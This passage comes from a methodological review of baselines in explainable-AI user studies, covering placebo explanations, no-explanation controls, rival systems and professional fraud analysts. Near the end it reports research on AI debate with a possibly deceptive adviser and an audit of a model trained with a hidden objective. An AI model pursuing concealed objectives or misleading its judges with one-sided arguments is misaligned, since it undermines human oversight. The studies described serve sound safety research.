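Langer and colleagues also tried a larger request, of 20 pages. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) summarise the results in *Beyond Satisfaction* as showing that people more readily accepted an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience was small. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason's content only when something prompts them to. A loan officer with thousands of pounds at stake may be more like someone facing the 20-page request, and so more likely to consider an explanation's content.

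Eiband and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebos and ten saw real explanations. One placebo told people to enter their age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real version added that the algorithm would use these details to calculate figures such as a minimum calorie intake.

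Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the no-explanation group chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

This study is only a pilot, with ten people per group, all with a background in IT. The placebo also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that people would get the best result from the recommendation since the algorithm had calculated it. The real explanation included the same promise, but the no-explanation group never saw it. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the presence of an explanation.

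Eiband and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider a placebo as a baseline, since otherwise they can't attribute an effect to what an explanation says. A study with all three groups can split the total effect in two:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The first bracket is the effect of showing people something that looks like an explanation. The second is the effect of replacing the empty explanation with a real one. The second isn't exactly the effect of the content alone, because people who are busy reading a useful explanation may be less influenced by its presence.

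### Empty explanations in teaching

Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments with all three groups. In both, they used explanations to teach people a task and then tested them without help.

The later experiment was about Social Security, the American state pension, which pays more per month to people who claim it later. The researchers used an online calculator to work out the best ages for imaginary people to claim. They divided 189 participants equally into three groups and gave everyone ten practice problems, each followed by the right answer. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw a placebo, such as a statement that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The third group saw the answer with an informative explanation, such as that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments.

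The earlier experiment was the chess study with the placebo "This move is the most advantageous", and it taught people two attacking tactics. Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle by combining the number of moves and the time taken:

score = 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds)

| Average test result | No explanation | Placebo | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security: error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
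| Chess: score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the Social Security test, people who had seen informative explanations made smaller errors than people who had seen placebos (p = .0025). They did not differ significantly from the group without explanations (p = .0733). In chess, the informative group again did better than the placebo group (p = .024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations.

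Informative explanations reduced the average Social Security error by 0.53 years compared with placebos and by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. These figures differ because the placebo group did 0.18 years worse than the no-explanation group, which could easily be due to chance (p = .47). The results therefore don't show that explanations were useful compared with a placebo but useless compared with nothing. For a pension adviser deciding whether to add explanations, the relevant figure is 0.35 years, because the alternative is to give clients no explanation.

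The result also depends on how the researchers count errors. Participants earned a bonus for each answer, which shrank by a quarter for every year of error and reached zero at four years. By this measure, the informative group did beat the no-explanation group (p = .036). Answers that were four and eight years off both earned nothing, so very large errors had less influence on the result.

People's satisfaction did not reflect these differences in learning. In the Social Security study, participants who saw placebos and those who saw informative explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The informative explanations did not get significantly higher ratings for helpfulness (p = .091), but the researchers couldn't show that those ratings were equal either. The no-explanation group didn't rate the agent because it had seen no explanations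 to judge.

Shymanski and colleagues also found that people who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39 between error and satisfaction). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to error (r = −0.07), so a survey about the agent would have been a poor way to find out who had learned something.

Both studies undermine one argument for using placebos, that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. In the Social Security study, people who had seen placebos were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people who had seen nothing (p = .61). In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers suspect that the chess explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

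The placebo seemed to affect how people played during practice. Everyone saw a recommended move after a mistake, but people who also saw an empty sentence scored higher than people who saw only the recommendation (0.130 against 0.119, p = .024). Perhaps the sentence made them more willing to act on the recommendation. The advantage disappeared in the test, where they had no help.

The chess results are less reliable than the Social Security results. The researchers discarded puzzles that people didn't finish, spent more than five minutes on, or made more than ten mistakes on. This left 70 of the 97 people who took the test, and reduced the informative group from 37 to 25. Excluding people for poor performance after random assignment can make the groups differ in ability, even if they started out alike.

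### Why two measures of trust disagreed

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, compared all three conditions on Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises, with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. Twelve pupils read an explanation that an exercise matched their level, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read that the website recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw only the recommendation.

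The pupils did five exercises and then filled in a questionnaire. Their scores on a measure that combined several aspects of trust were significantly higher with the real explanation than with the placebo (p = .013) or no explanation (p = .014). When asked only whether they trusted Wiski's recommendations, they did not report significantly more trust with the real explanation than with the placebo (p = .94) or no explanation (p = .14).

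Ooge and colleagues take this as a sign that one question can't capture the many sides of trust. But it also matters that the combined score averaged three parts: beliefs about the website's competence, goodwill and honesty; the intention to use it again; and how transparent the pupils thought it was. Of these, an explanation most directly changes transparency, which showed the clearest difference between the real explanation and none (p = .002). Transparency ratings were also almost unrelated to the answers to the single question (a rank correlation of 0.16). If researchers include transparency in their definition of trust, an explanation can raise trust just because people notice that it is there.

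This can't be the whole reason, because pupils given real explanations also scored higher than those given none on the beliefs about competence, goodwill and honesty taken together (p = .038). Beliefs about competence were closely related to answers to the single question, so the explanation probably raised trust in the ordinary sense a little. Most pupils' answers to the single question were already high, which left little room for improvement, and with a dozen people per group only a large difference would have been significant. The researchers also made many comparisons, so a few p-values just below .05 are not strong evidence.

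Unlike Eiband and colleagues, they found no significant difference in trust between the placebo and no explanation. However, pupils without an explanation accepted fewer recommendations than pupils with the placebo (p = .039) or the real explanation (p = .007). The placebo therefore had an effect much like the one at the copying machine, but it didn't show up in the trust questionnaire. Little was at stake in choosing the next exercise, as with the request to copy five pages.

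Most pupils in the placebo group noticed that the sentence gave them no information. One commented that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Another was satisfied, reasoning that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and could therefore be trusted. In the no-explanation group, two pupils believed they had received an explanation.

### Random heatmaps

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) compared real heatmaps with random ones, which served as a visual placebo, in its experiment on fake hotel reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The program classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Its heatmap shaded the ten words that carried the most weight, without showing whether they pointed towards a genuine review or a fake one. The placebo shaded ten words at random.

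In the reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the real heatmap raised accuracy by 10 points, and a random heatmap, whose shading carried no information, raised it by 7. The 95% confidence intervals are 7 to 13 points for the real heatmap and 3 to 10 for the random one. They imply a margin of error of roughly 3 points on the 3-point difference between them, so the real heatmap may have been hardly better than the random one.

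The reanalysis measures gains against the group that saw the reviews and the program's verdict, which was right 61.9% of the time. Lai and Tan use "control group" for a different group, which saw only the reviews and was right 51.1% of the time. People who saw the verdict and the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time.

The verdict-only group saw neither a heatmap nor any information about how good the program was. Lai and Tan gave another group the verdict and a statement that the program was about 87% accurate. This group was right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than the group with the heatmap, so the statement helped at least as much as the heatmap did. No group saw both the heatmap and the statement, so the experiment can't show whether a heatmap would help people who already know how accurate the program is.

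The heatmap probably worked in much the same way as that sentence, by persuading people to follow the program. People followed its verdict 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% of the time with the random one. Suppose they did so without any idea of when the program was right. Since there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong verdict is right, and if f is the share of verdicts that people follow, their accuracy is

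0.87f + 0.13(1 − f)

This calculation gives 71.2% for the real heatmap and 67.3% for the random one. The actual figures were 72.5% and about 69%, so extra agreement explains nearly all of the gain.

Lai and Tan conclude that the real heatmap had more than a placebo effect, because people followed the program more often with it than with the random one. The heatmap's content made a difference mainly by making the program more convincing. There is no sign that it helped people recognise the program's mistakes. People followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones with the random heatmap (p = .015), but not with the real one.

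Even a statement about accuracy can act as a placebo. Lai and Tan told some people that the program was about 50% accurate, which would be no better than a coin toss. These people still followed it more often than people who were told nothing. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the program was correct "5 out of 10 times".

### Building a fair placebo

A placebo pill works as a control because patients can't tell it from the drug. People can read an explanation, though, and may notice that it is empty. Researchers therefore can't hide the difference completely, but they can try to make the empty explanation match the real one in everything except content.

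The real explanation and the placebo should have about the same length, layout and position, and appear at the same point in the task. If the real explanation interrupts people for ten seconds, the placebo should too. Otherwise one group may decide better only because it had longer to think.

The placebo also has to leave out the content that the researchers want to test, without adding anything else. If the real explanation includes a confidence figure or a promise of a better result, the researchers should show this to every group or to none. In Eiband and colleagues' study, the people who chose the salad with the real explanation said they did so because the system was so certain. A confidence figure alone might have had the same effect.

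Shymanski and colleagues distinguish random and misleading explanations from placebos and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline. A random heatmap gives people false information about which words mattered to the program. This may distract them from more revealing words, which would make the real heatmap look better than it is. It may also make them read the review more closely, which would make the real heatmap look worse.

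The Eurovision explanations had a different problem. They weren't empty, even though they had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answers. One included a quoted line about it being too late and an argument that a theme of starting again would appeal to a wide audience. Someone could find that argument about the song convincing wherever it came from. A comparison with explanations like these can show whether it matters that an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer, but not whether people respond to content at all.

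Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible, although others had reservations. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known from the lyrics, but Spillner and colleagues report that nobody pointed this out.

Researchers can check whether a placebo explanation is empty by showing it to a separate group without the AI's answer. If this group judges the cases better than people who see neither the explanation nor the answer, the placebo contains useful information. Casolin and colleagues used a similar method with real explanations, asking people to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone.

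A placebo explanation can lower trust when people notice that it is empty. A loan officer who reads that an application failed "because the algorithm calculated it" may feel brushed off by the bank and trust the program less than if she had seen no reason. In Ooge and colleagues' sample, the placebo group gave the website the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity, though the differences from the no-explanation group were not significant. If the placebo lowers trust, a real explanation would look good beside it even without raising trust, so researchers should keep a no-explanation group as well.

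Researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether the explanation told them anything, but they shouldn't exclude those who say no. More people in the placebo group will say no, and they may be the more careful readers, so excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable.

Instead of an obviously empty sentence, a bank could show officers a chart of the features that influence the program most on average, identical for every application. The chart would be accurate and look like the real one, but contain nothing about the individual applicant. Officers could still learn from it how the program generally works. If they decided as well with this chart as with the real one, the bank would know that reasons specific to each applicant added nothing to a general description of the program, but not that explanations were useless.

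## Comparisons with other systems and simpler aids

A bank choosing software compares it with other software, not with a placebo it would never install. Many researchers test explanations the same way. They give one group of people system A and another group system B, and report which group did better.

Comparing two explanation systems helps a buyer who has to pick one, but it can't show that either is worth having. Suppose loan officers get 67% of applications right with explanations from system A and 65% with explanations from system B. Both systems helped if the officers would have got 62% right with the AI's recommendation alone, but the bank should switch both off if they would have got 70%. To find out which is true, researchers need a third group that sees the recommendation without an explanation.

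### A chat assistant, a dashboard and neither

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, reports a study of whether people understand a model better if they can explore it in conversation. The researchers, who expected that this would help, had 306 people decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with a recommendation from a program that was right 70% of the time.

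Each of the five groups had about 61 people. The control group saw only the recommendation. The dashboard group could click through five kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and a counterfactual. A third group got the same five explanations from a chat assistant with ready-made questions. For a fourth group, the assistant also commented on the three features each person had named as most important. The last group could type anything to an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers added this version of the assistant after preregistering the study.

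| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat | Chat with comments | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

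People with either the dashboard or the basic chat were far more likely than the control group to give up a right answer when the program contradicted it. The researchers would have missed this without a control group, because the two interfaces didn't differ significantly on understanding, trust or reliance. A bank comparing only those two would probably have picked the dashboard because it was quicker. The chat did make people significantly more willing to accept good advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = .059), and all of them did worse than someone who followed every recommendation would have done.

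The program was wrong about three of the ten applications, so each person's score for keeping a right answer depends on at most three decisions. But the drop is large and appeared with all four interfaces.

The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People with the dashboard or either of the button-based chats found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did, so the benefit came from having explanations, whether or not they were in a conversation.

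The GPT-4 group scored lower than the other explanation groups on what He and colleagues call objective understanding. They measured it by comparing the features each person named as important with the model's SHAP ranking. This measure is doubtful, because someone who understood that the model relied on credit history, but disagreed with that, would also get a low score.

Adding a third group that gets no explanation makes the comparison between A and B less precise. If N people take part and their scores have standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference between A and B is 4σ²/N with two equal groups and 6σ²/N with three. The confidence interval is therefore about 22% wider (a factor of √1.5). This loss of precision is modest, and it is worth accepting to learn whether the better of the two improves on no explanation.

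### Photographs against synthetic images

An explanation that helps people more than no explanation may still be no better than a simpler aid. An image-recognition network contains thousands of units, each of which responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. To show what a unit responds to, researchers can use feature visualisation, in which a computer generates an image and adjusts it until the unit's response is as strong as possible.

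Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict the behaviour of units in Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw synthetic images representing a unit's strongest and weakest responses, then chose which of two new photographs would produce a strong response. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

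Borowski and colleagues also tested people with ordinary photographs, as a baseline for the synthetic images. They chose photographs from an existing collection that the unit responded to very strongly or very weakly. These helped people more than the synthetic images did. With the photographs, people were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster than with the synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same result, both for novices and for people who knew such networks well.

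The photographs had one advantage, because the new images were also photographs and so looked more like them. The researchers defend testing on photographs, arguing that people need to understand how networks respond to real images. That seems right for predicting a response, but a photograph may be less useful for identifying exactly what a unit detects, since a picture of a dog on a lawn doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the dog or the grass.

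The result held with later networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on nine networks, and synthetic images never outperformed photographs. One possible reason, given in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), is that synthetic images pass through most of Inception V1 along very different paths from photographs.

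*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the test itself. The researchers replaced the photographs that a unit responded to most with photographs from the middle of its range, which should be almost uninformative, but kept the ones it responded to least. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people were right 60.0% of the time with the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% with ViT-B/32. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer by seeing what the unit did not respond to.

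Accounting for baselines can change how networks rank. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported a score of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, ViT-B/32 does better, scoring about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The flaw probably doesn't explain why people did better with photographs than with synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strong-response image and no weak-response ones, they couldn't answer by elimination, but they still did better with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (65%).

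Comparing visualisations only with each other can hide how well people do without any. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one the network favoured. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no visualisation were right 83% of the time. Even a perfect visualisation could have added only 17 percentage points, and two very different ones could have looked equally good. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the main experiment kept the group without visualisations, and what people saw affected how often they chose correctly.

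### Language-model explanations against the sources

An obvious baseline for an explanation written by a language model is the text it draws on. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge whether 20 claims were true. Crowdworkers had written the claims to fool other people. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

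With 16 people per group, accuracy was 59% for those who saw only the claim, 73% for those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and 74% for those who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation instead of the passages. People took about 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. The explanation is the better tool on these overall figures, but the results differ when ChatGPT's right and wrong verdicts are counted separately.

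| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If it is right on a share p, and people behave as they did in the experiment, explanations and passages lead to equal accuracy when

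0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.70. A more accurate model would therefore favour explanations on average, while people who read them would remain more exposed to its mistakes.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people given both passages and an explanation did no better than people given passages alone, and possibly worse. They seem to have read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim. This comparison is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, and ChatGPT was wrong on only about four or five claims per person.

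The study also doesn't show whether the explanation was better than the verdict alone, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons. Anyone who copied every verdict would have been right about 78% of the time, more often than the people who read the explanations.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model and larger groups. They had 162 people check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an explanation by the language model GPT-OSS-20B.

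| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .08), but the averages imply that people accepted far more of the wrong answers when they had an explanation (roughly 60%) than when they had the article (26%) or the paragraphs (19%).

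This comparison was unfair, however, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants had good reason to expect an independent check, but the explanations mostly defended the answer, although the model sometimes ignored the instruction and explained why an answer was wrong. The experiment shows how easily a one-sided explanation misleads people who expect an honest one. To learn whether explanations are worse than passages, the researchers would need to allow explanations that reject the answer.

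In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues had 208 people check facts with an AI's help. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. This may be why the result differs from that of Irons and colleagues, whose explanation group couldn't open the article. The result is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

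### Matching the information

Two interfaces may produce different results because of what they contain rather than how they present it. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages that the other group read, so the explanations contained few facts that the passages lacked, but they also gave a verdict. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of explanatory prose with the effect of being given the answer.

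This problem particularly affects interactive explanations. Someone who can move sliders and watch the explanation change will usually see more of the model's behaviour than someone with a fixed picture. If the person with the sliders understands the model better, the extra information may have helped, rather than being able to interact with the explanation.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the two. In a laboratory, they gave 64 students 30 minutes to work out how a model classified ten cases. Each case had five numbers, labelled only A to E so that nobody could rely on everyday knowledge. The students could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals, with some of the numbers changed, as they liked.

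Settings made the program more likely to change some numbers than others. One group had fixed settings, the program varied them at random for another, and students in the third group set them with sliders.

| | Fixed | Random | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

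Students with sliders explored about twice as much as students with fixed settings, but they did no better on the test and found the work more frustrating. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.6 points for the effect of sliders compared with fixed settings. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this task, but the model was simple and students in every group did well, so sliders might help more with a complicated model.

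The groups were also less closely matched than they seem. Everyone had access to unlimited counterfactuals, but people with fixed settings could never see what happened when the program had to keep a number unchanged. The random and slider groups are the better comparison because they could see the same kinds of counterfactual, but students still chose different settings from the ones the program picked. A stricter design would pair people so that one moves the sliders and the other sees the same counterfactuals in the same order. Any remaining difference would then come from having control of the sliders.

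Since every student received explanations, the study can't show whether counterfactuals taught them anything they couldn't have learned from a plain list of cases and classifications.

### Debate and the choice of baseline

AI safety researchers face the related problem of how people can judge answers from a system that knows more than they do. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The arguments are a kind of explanation, and an experiment can test judges with and without them.

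*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) did this with human writers in place of AI. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text choose the right answer. The researchers suspected that judges needed to see each side respond to the other, so they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

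*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different baseline. It used hard questions about science fiction stories and compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for one answer. With human debaters and advisers, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy (p = .04).

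This doesn't contradict the earlier results. A judge who hears only an advocate for the wrong answer may do worse than one who hears no one, so debate could beat consultancy and still be no better than having no adviser. The debates also differed in format from Parrish and colleagues' fixed written rounds, and may have been better. Telling these possibilities apart would require a group of judges with the same access to the story but no adviser.

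The fact-checking study by Si and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. One group read arguments for both sides, in effect a very short debate. When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, people who read both arguments were right 56% of the time, against 35% for people who read only the single explanation. When it was right, they were right 73% of the time, against 87%. ChatGPT was right about most claims, so the single explanation was better on average. If ChatGPT had been right only half the time, the figures in the table would give 61% for the single explanation, 64.5% for the debate and 66.5% for the Wikipedia passages.

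A debate study needs to report how often the single adviser is wrong, because its designers can make debate look better by giving the adviser more wrong answers to defend. Consultancy, the single-adviser setup, is a sensible baseline for an organisation worried that its AI adviser may be deceptive. An organisation that could give its staff the source documents instead needs to know whether debate helps them more than the documents do.

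### Audits and simulated judges

In an audit, people judge the model instead of a single answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

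This is encouraging for auditors who have full access, but it doesn't show that teams succeeded because of tools for reading a model's internals. The successful teams also had the training data, and with only four teams, skill or luck could matter a great deal. To test the tools, researchers would need many teams with the same data and time, and would give the tools to a random half.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman built a small audit of this kind in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, with a language model as the auditor. They trained two text generators, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless ones. The auditor received a piece of text and one generator's continuation of it, and had to classify that generator as toxic or not. In some conditions it also received short descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal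 activity into thousands of separate features. These descriptions served as the explanation.

The auditor was no more accurate with one or two features than with none. Its accuracy rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five features, respectively. An ideal reasoner would have gained little from seeing more than three features, so the auditor was not using all the information in the first three.

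A small flaw in the comparison is that the instructions with features told the auditor it was a security analyst, while those without features did not. The role alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the auditor had the same role with one feature and did not improve. A more serious limit is that Qwen3-14B both acted as the auditor and wrote the feature descriptions, which might be less clear to people than to the model that wrote them. The experiment also didn't test a simpler aid, such as showing the auditor five continuations instead of one, which might have revealed a toxic generator more easily.

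Simulated judges are most useful when there are too many explanations for people to test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' task with a measure of image similarity, which picks whichever new image looks more like the reference images. This lets researchers score any unit or combination of units without recruiting anyone. A simulation can also show, before a user study, that a task is too easy or that an explanation contains almost no useful information.

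But a simulated judge reads everything it receives, which people often don't do. It doesn't get bored, skip the explanation to save time, or grow to trust a system over several weeks. It can also fail to reproduce people's misjudgements of how well they understand something. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the features of the network DINOv2, but they predicted where those features would appear less accurately than for any of the other five networks. An automatic accuracy score would not have shown this overconfidence. A simulation of the wildlife task would need to reproduce people's readiness to accept a fluent defence of a wrong answer, and researchers could check that only by running the study with people.

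### Choosing a fair rival

Researchers who compare a new explanation method with a rival need to put the same effort into both, because they know their own method better and may spend much less time on the other. Zimmermann and colleagues faced this problem because other researchers had refined feature visualisation mainly for one network, GoogLeNet. They adjusted the most important settings separately for each network, so that the synthetic images activated units to a comparable degree across networks. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, they found no generally accepted method of producing such images.

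Simple aids need tuning too. Irons and colleagues used a rule of thumb to settle on showing three paragraphs, while Si and colleagues had shown ten. People shown three paragraphs accepted only 64.7% of the answers, although 70% were right, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. Piloting different numbers of paragraphs might have produced a stronger baseline.

The claim determines whether the two systems should contain the same information. A bank choosing between two products can compare them as they are, even if only one looks up an applicant's employer. But a researcher who claims that conversation explains a model better than a dashboard does has to put the same facts in both, as He and colleagues did when they tested their button-based chat.

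Participants also need equal practice with each system. People who are used to bar charts but new to counterfactual explanations may do better with the charts for that reason alone. Kölmel and colleagues gave everyone a tutorial and excluded students who failed a short test on it. In He and colleagues' study, the groups with explanations learned to use their interface beforehand, while the control group saw only a practice example.

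Comparing aids over equal time on the task can reverse a result. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, a person could check about 59 claims an hour with explanations but 24 with passages. Someone with a long queue of claims might prefer the explanations, while someone with one important claim should read the passages. Researchers can set a time limit that matches the real job, or report both accuracy and time.

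Studies should compare the explanation with an aid that people would really use. For a loan officer, that might be the program's confidence, a list of similar past loans, or a five-minute conversation with a colleague. An explanation would easily outperform a hundred-page manual because people wouldn't read the manual.

Researchers can unintentionally hide this problem. Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who hadn't opened the article or had opened too few of the paragraphs or explanations, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their results therefore describe people who used the aid they were given. Outside an experiment, people may skip a full article more often than a short explanation, which would reduce the article's advantage in helping them catch mistakes.

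## Studies with professionals and in deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were new to the task. Professionals can judge whether what an explanation highlights matters, and their mistakes at work can harm someone's health or finances. But they are scarce and busy, so studies of them often include only a handful of people or a few dozen cases.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

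An online retailer uses a random forest to give each card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically accepts payments that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. Human analysts review the payments in between, which the model is least sure about, using details such as the addresses, the items and the card's history.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on past payments from a retailer. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also a model's fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, as identified by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

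| What the analysts saw | Correct | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments refused | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score seemed to make the analysts less accurate (p = .08, under the researchers' threshold of .10), and the explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. None of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in the paper's tests, although according to the abstract all three improved on it. Across the three explanation conditions combined, analysts were about 7 points more accurate than with the score alone, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 15 points.

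The three methods often explained the same score differently. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only one or two of their six features in common. LIME listed the same feature for 89.7% of payments. The analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the same three analysts. The new team, which included four of the original researchers, thought the first experiment differed too much from the real job. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those analysts really review, and the analysts could only accept or refuse them. The new experiment used the real fraud rate and also let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.

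The team added two placebo conditions. One showed features picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts judged 500 payments in each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Correct | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments refused | Escalated | Time per payment | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
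| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

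This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue, and the analysts did about as well with random features as with real ones. They averaged 82.0% accuracy across the three real explanations, about the same as with the score alone. The margin of error on that comparison is about 4 points either way, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

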